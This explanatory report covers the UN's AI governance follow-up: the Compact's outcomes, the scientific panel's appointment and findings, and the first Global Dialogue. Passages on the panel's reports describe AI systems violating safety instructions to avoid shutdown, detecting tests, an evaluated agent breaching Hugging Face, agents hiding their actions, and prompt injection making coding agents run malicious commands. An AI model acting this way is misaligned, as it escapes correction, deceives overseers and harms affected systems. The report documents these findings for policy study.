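| 6. Data framework | Request for a working group on data governance | Changed | Report due by the Assembly's 2026–27 session |
| 7. AI office | Request for a plan for a digital office | Changed | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies at work |

Governments did not reject any of the seven proposals outright, but only the panel and the dialogue kept their original form. The standards database is close to what the Advisory Body wanted, although the Compact did not require one. ITU runs it with two other standards organizations, ISO and IEC, and Scarabino (2026) presented it to governments as the "AI Standards Exchange Database". The data working group covers more than AI training data, the subject of the Advisory Body's proposal. It belongs to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology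 for Development, and governments left open whether it would produce any principles.

The Advisory Body wanted a small Secretariat office for AI alone, but from April onward the draft Compact provided for one that would coordinate digital and emerging technology in general. In May, the co-facilitators specified that it would build on the envoy's office. The adopted text required the Secretary-General to consult governments and submit a detailed plan for the office's functions, staff and budget. The resulting Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) now coordinates the scientific panel's secretariat, which is one of the tasks the Advisory Body intended for the AI office.

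### Follow-up among UN entities

HLCP met in Madrid on 7 and 8 October 2024, two weeks after the Summit. Its chair, Inger Andersen, reminded members that carrying out the Compact was outside the committee's remit. The working group proposed a year of activities that included the white paper's toolbox, a shared set of categories for guidance on AI, and more AI expertise within the UN. Most members supported the toolbox but wanted details. They also asked how the group would relate to the planned digital office, and told it to focus on a few results it could deliver within 12 months. The committee extended the group for those 12 months and approved a revised plan in March 2025.

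The main product was the UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable public website. According to the UN Chief Executives Board (2026), it listed more than 700 AI initiatives from over 50 entities when the group reported back in October 2025. ITU put the total at over 800 the following March. The Hub makes it easier to see which entities are active in a field, but it is only a partial substitute for the toolbox because it mainly lists projects rather than instruments. The Board does not mention a finished toolbox in its accounts of the group's last year.

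ITU also runs a sandbox that offers computing power, data and models to researchers, companies and policymakers. Its purpose is broader than the risk assessment the white paper described.

HLCP ended the working group's mandate in October 2025. The Secretary-General had given guidance on this as chair of the CEB, and HLCP's chair had announced months earlier that the mandate would not be extended again. The stated reason was that the committee's subgroups are temporary and handle internal coordination. Members wanted coordination on AI to continue and supported turning the group into an independent body outside HLCP.

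The group has kept its name, and ITU and UNESCO still lead it and provide its secretariat. It has over 60 member entities, according to ITU's March 2026 document. Governments have begun to refer to the group in their decisions. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up the panel and the dialogue, they asked the Secretary-General to draw on the group's capacity to support both. A December 2025 resolution on the information society gave the group the job of mapping the UN's training and other capacity-building work on AI.

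It shares the coordinating role with two other bodies. A Working Group on Digital Technologies, created to help implement the Pact, has its own subgroup on AI, which ITU also co-chairs. ODET has a system-wide coordinating role under the Compact. The Advisory Body had criticized the UN's work on AI for lacking an overall strategy, and three bodies could now supply one. Shared leadership may keep them consistent, but governments did not put any of them in charge of the others when they adopted the Compact.

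## How were the scientific panel and the global dialogue set up, and what have they done?

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. It adopted the resolution without a vote, eleven months after governments had agreed in the Compact to create both bodies. In February 2026, however, the United States demanded a vote on the panel's 40 members and opposed them. The panel still published a preliminary report on 1 July, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva the following week.

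### What governments agreed in 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, described the main dispute. Developing countries wanted a channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Countries in the global North opposed such a channel. Most governments agreed that technology companies should have no influence over the panel, and that UN entities should give it only practical support.

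The Secretary-General had to issue an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But governments did not require the disclosures to be published or specify when a member must withdraw from work on a subject.

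The panel synthesizes existing research and may not prescribe policy. Neither body may deal with military AI. Support must come from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, which donors must make public.

| | Advisory Body's proposal (2024) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 30 to 50, in a personal capacity | 40, in a personal capacity, for three years |
| Leadership | Steering committee | Two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |
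| Main output | Annual report | Annual report, presented at the Dialogue |
| Shorter outputs | Quarterly digests, and extra reports on new risks | Thematic briefs when the panel considers them necessary |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Review | By the Secretary-General after three to five years | By the General Assembly, possibly in 2027 |

The Assembly kept most of the Advisory Body's design for the panel but halved the number of Dialogues. It also retained the decision on the panel's future. If governments decide in 2027, they will have only the preliminary report, one annual report and some briefs by which to judge the panel.

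### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them before Secretary-General António Guterres made his selection. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed the people on his list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 Member States did not vote. AP (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia supported the list, as did China and Russia.

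The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the selection had not been transparent. According to the UN's account of the meeting, she also urged the organization to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

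The complaint about regulation does not fit the resolution, which gives neither body the power to make rules. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because governments had required the criteria to be published but not the reasons for choosing one candidate over another. However, the United States had let this procedure pass in August without requesting a vote, although it requested one on another text the same day, according to the UN.

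Supporters gave different reasons. Spain's delegate argued that no state could build the necessary governance alone. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc of developing countries known as the Group of 77 and China, wanted the bloc's members to have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, and the European Union stressed scientific independence. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The UN's account does not include an explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

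### The preliminary report

Guterres attended the panel's first meeting in New York on 3 March. The members first met in person in Madrid in April, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The members had four months to write their preliminary report, which, like the Advisory Body's final report, represents broad agreement, not unanimity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. On a test of PhD-level science questions, it rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95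 percent. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months.

Meanwhile, testing has become less reliable. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that companies choose to share. A model may have memorized a test's published answers or may detect that it is being tested. In laboratory studies, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

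The panel saw a particular challenge in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. Advanced models can also help defenders. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs with their help in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

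A few countries and companies control AI. The United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 percent. Private companies produced 91 percent of that year's notable models.

The evidence on benefits is more conditional. In India, AI helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved patients' sight because an existing care network provided treatment. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in mathematics practice but worse in a later assessment. A tutoring system that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 percent and reduced the harm to later results. Language also limits the benefits. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous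 insecticides".

The panel found no clear answer on how AI affects jobs. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel was also unsure whether productivity gains in single tasks would lead to economy-wide growth, and how much AI increases the risk of deliberately created pandemics.

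The scientific panel counted over 40 types of governance instruments but, two years after the white paper, still found little evidence of how well they work. It plans a brief on the subject.

The report shows some signs of haste. According to the summary, automated laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster, but the chapters report only that they have produced data more than ten times faster, which need not lead to ten times as many discoveries. The report also cites UNCTAD for the claim that 118 countries are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. This figure appears to be the Advisory Body's count, which covered only seven initiatives.

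Some passages also come close to recommendations. The panel described a UN platform as a promising place for ongoing talks between companies, governments and scientists, and suggested that the Secretary-General's proposed fund might help countries pay for AI development. Critics who suspect the UN of seeking a larger role could object to such statements because the panel is supposed to avoid prescribing policy.

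### The thematic briefs

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

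The panel drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

The UN Innovation Network's later *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which the network listed on 20 November, reports that the panel found countries can benefit from AI without developing the most advanced models. Applications for specific tasks have already produced documented benefits in health and agriculture. The panel also found that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, and that countries can test models themselves with questions written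 by native speakers.

The briefs let the panel respond to events within months, but Oweke pointed out that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. This matters most for briefs like the one on the Hugging Face breach, in which the panel drew lessons from a recent incident and published an unedited text.

### Is the panel independent, and does it duplicate other work?

Political selection could weaken the panel's scientific credibility. The Secretary-General had to consider nationality and gender as well as expertise, and the Assembly voted on the members. Ukraine's objection to Neznamov shows that disputes between states can extend to individual experts.

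Governments influenced who wrote the report but did not approve its contents. By contrast, governments in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, and each cycle takes six to seven years. Oweke argued in the Council on Foreign Relations article that such bodies need legitimacy with governments as well as scientific credibility, because governments may ignore experts who work in complete isolation. Giving governments a role in choosing the members is a fairly limited way to provide that legitimacy.

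Company ties may be a more serious problem. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. The limit of two members per employer does not restrict the total number from industry. Excluding everyone from industry would deprive the panel of people who know the leading models from the inside, so clear rules on conflicts of interest would be better. The resolution did not establish how the panel should set its rules of procedure. In February, the United Kingdom asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result.

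Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the panel's definition of AI systems in its report as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argued that this wording hides the people who design and train the systems and could lead policymakers to overlook them too. The criticism is fair for the definition but less so for the report as a whole. The panel attributed harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledged, and also explained that private companies make many of the choices about training data, safeguards and release.

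The panel's work also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, a series that began with the 2023 summit at Bletchley. Bengio chairs that project too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarized the evidence on general-purpose AI. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers. The panel cited this report for some of its main points, including the evidence dilemma.

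The panel has so far added little new on safety, but governments asked it to synthesize existing research, and the Advisory Body had expected it to use the safety report. The panel also covers subjects such as farming, education and culture, and its members come from 37 countries. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the co-chairs described their report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those of countries that do not develop AI.

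### The first Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it. The UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists 163 country delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organizations from outside government. Another account gives a figure of over 4,200 participants, perhaps because it counts registrations.

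The panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. High-level government speakers then had two hours, and companies, researchers and civil society groups had one. Later sessions covered topics such as AI's social and economic effects and the gaps between countries. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reported that, before the meeting, Tammsaar said developing countries feared falling too far behind to ever catch up.

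López and Tammsaar published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions require investment and cooperation.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
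- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These points are broad enough for most governments to accept, and none contains a specific commitment. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs also recorded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

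In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns compared the written statements and concluded that human rights divide countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights.

This is only moderate evidence of a split. A government that leaves a subject out of a short statement may have other priorities, and all Member States had accepted human rights as a theme when they adopted the resolution. The difference also does not follow the usual blocs. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 and China in February, while Japan belongs to the G7.

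### Can a dialogue without binding rules change anything?

The resolution does not require governments to act on what they hear at the Dialogue. Two co-chairs wrote the Geneva summary, and governments did not negotiate it. Ayalew and colleagues also found little in the statements about where governments could work to stop AI from endangering peace or security. This gap became more important when the panel's members suggested in their September brief that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

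Supporters can reply that binding rules were not an option, since the United States opposed even an advisory panel. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when other ways for countries and civil society to cooperate are disappearing. Ayalew and colleagues thought talks on access to AI technology could produce commitments, because the subject came up repeatedly in Geneva and fits the UN's work on development.

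The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology, and the panel will present its next annual report there. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs. Unlike López and Tammsaar, they are required by the resolution to hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance.

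The result will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Common understandings would not bind anyone, but governments would have to negotiate them, which would make it harder to describe disagreements only in general terms. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. The current panel members' terms run until February 2029.
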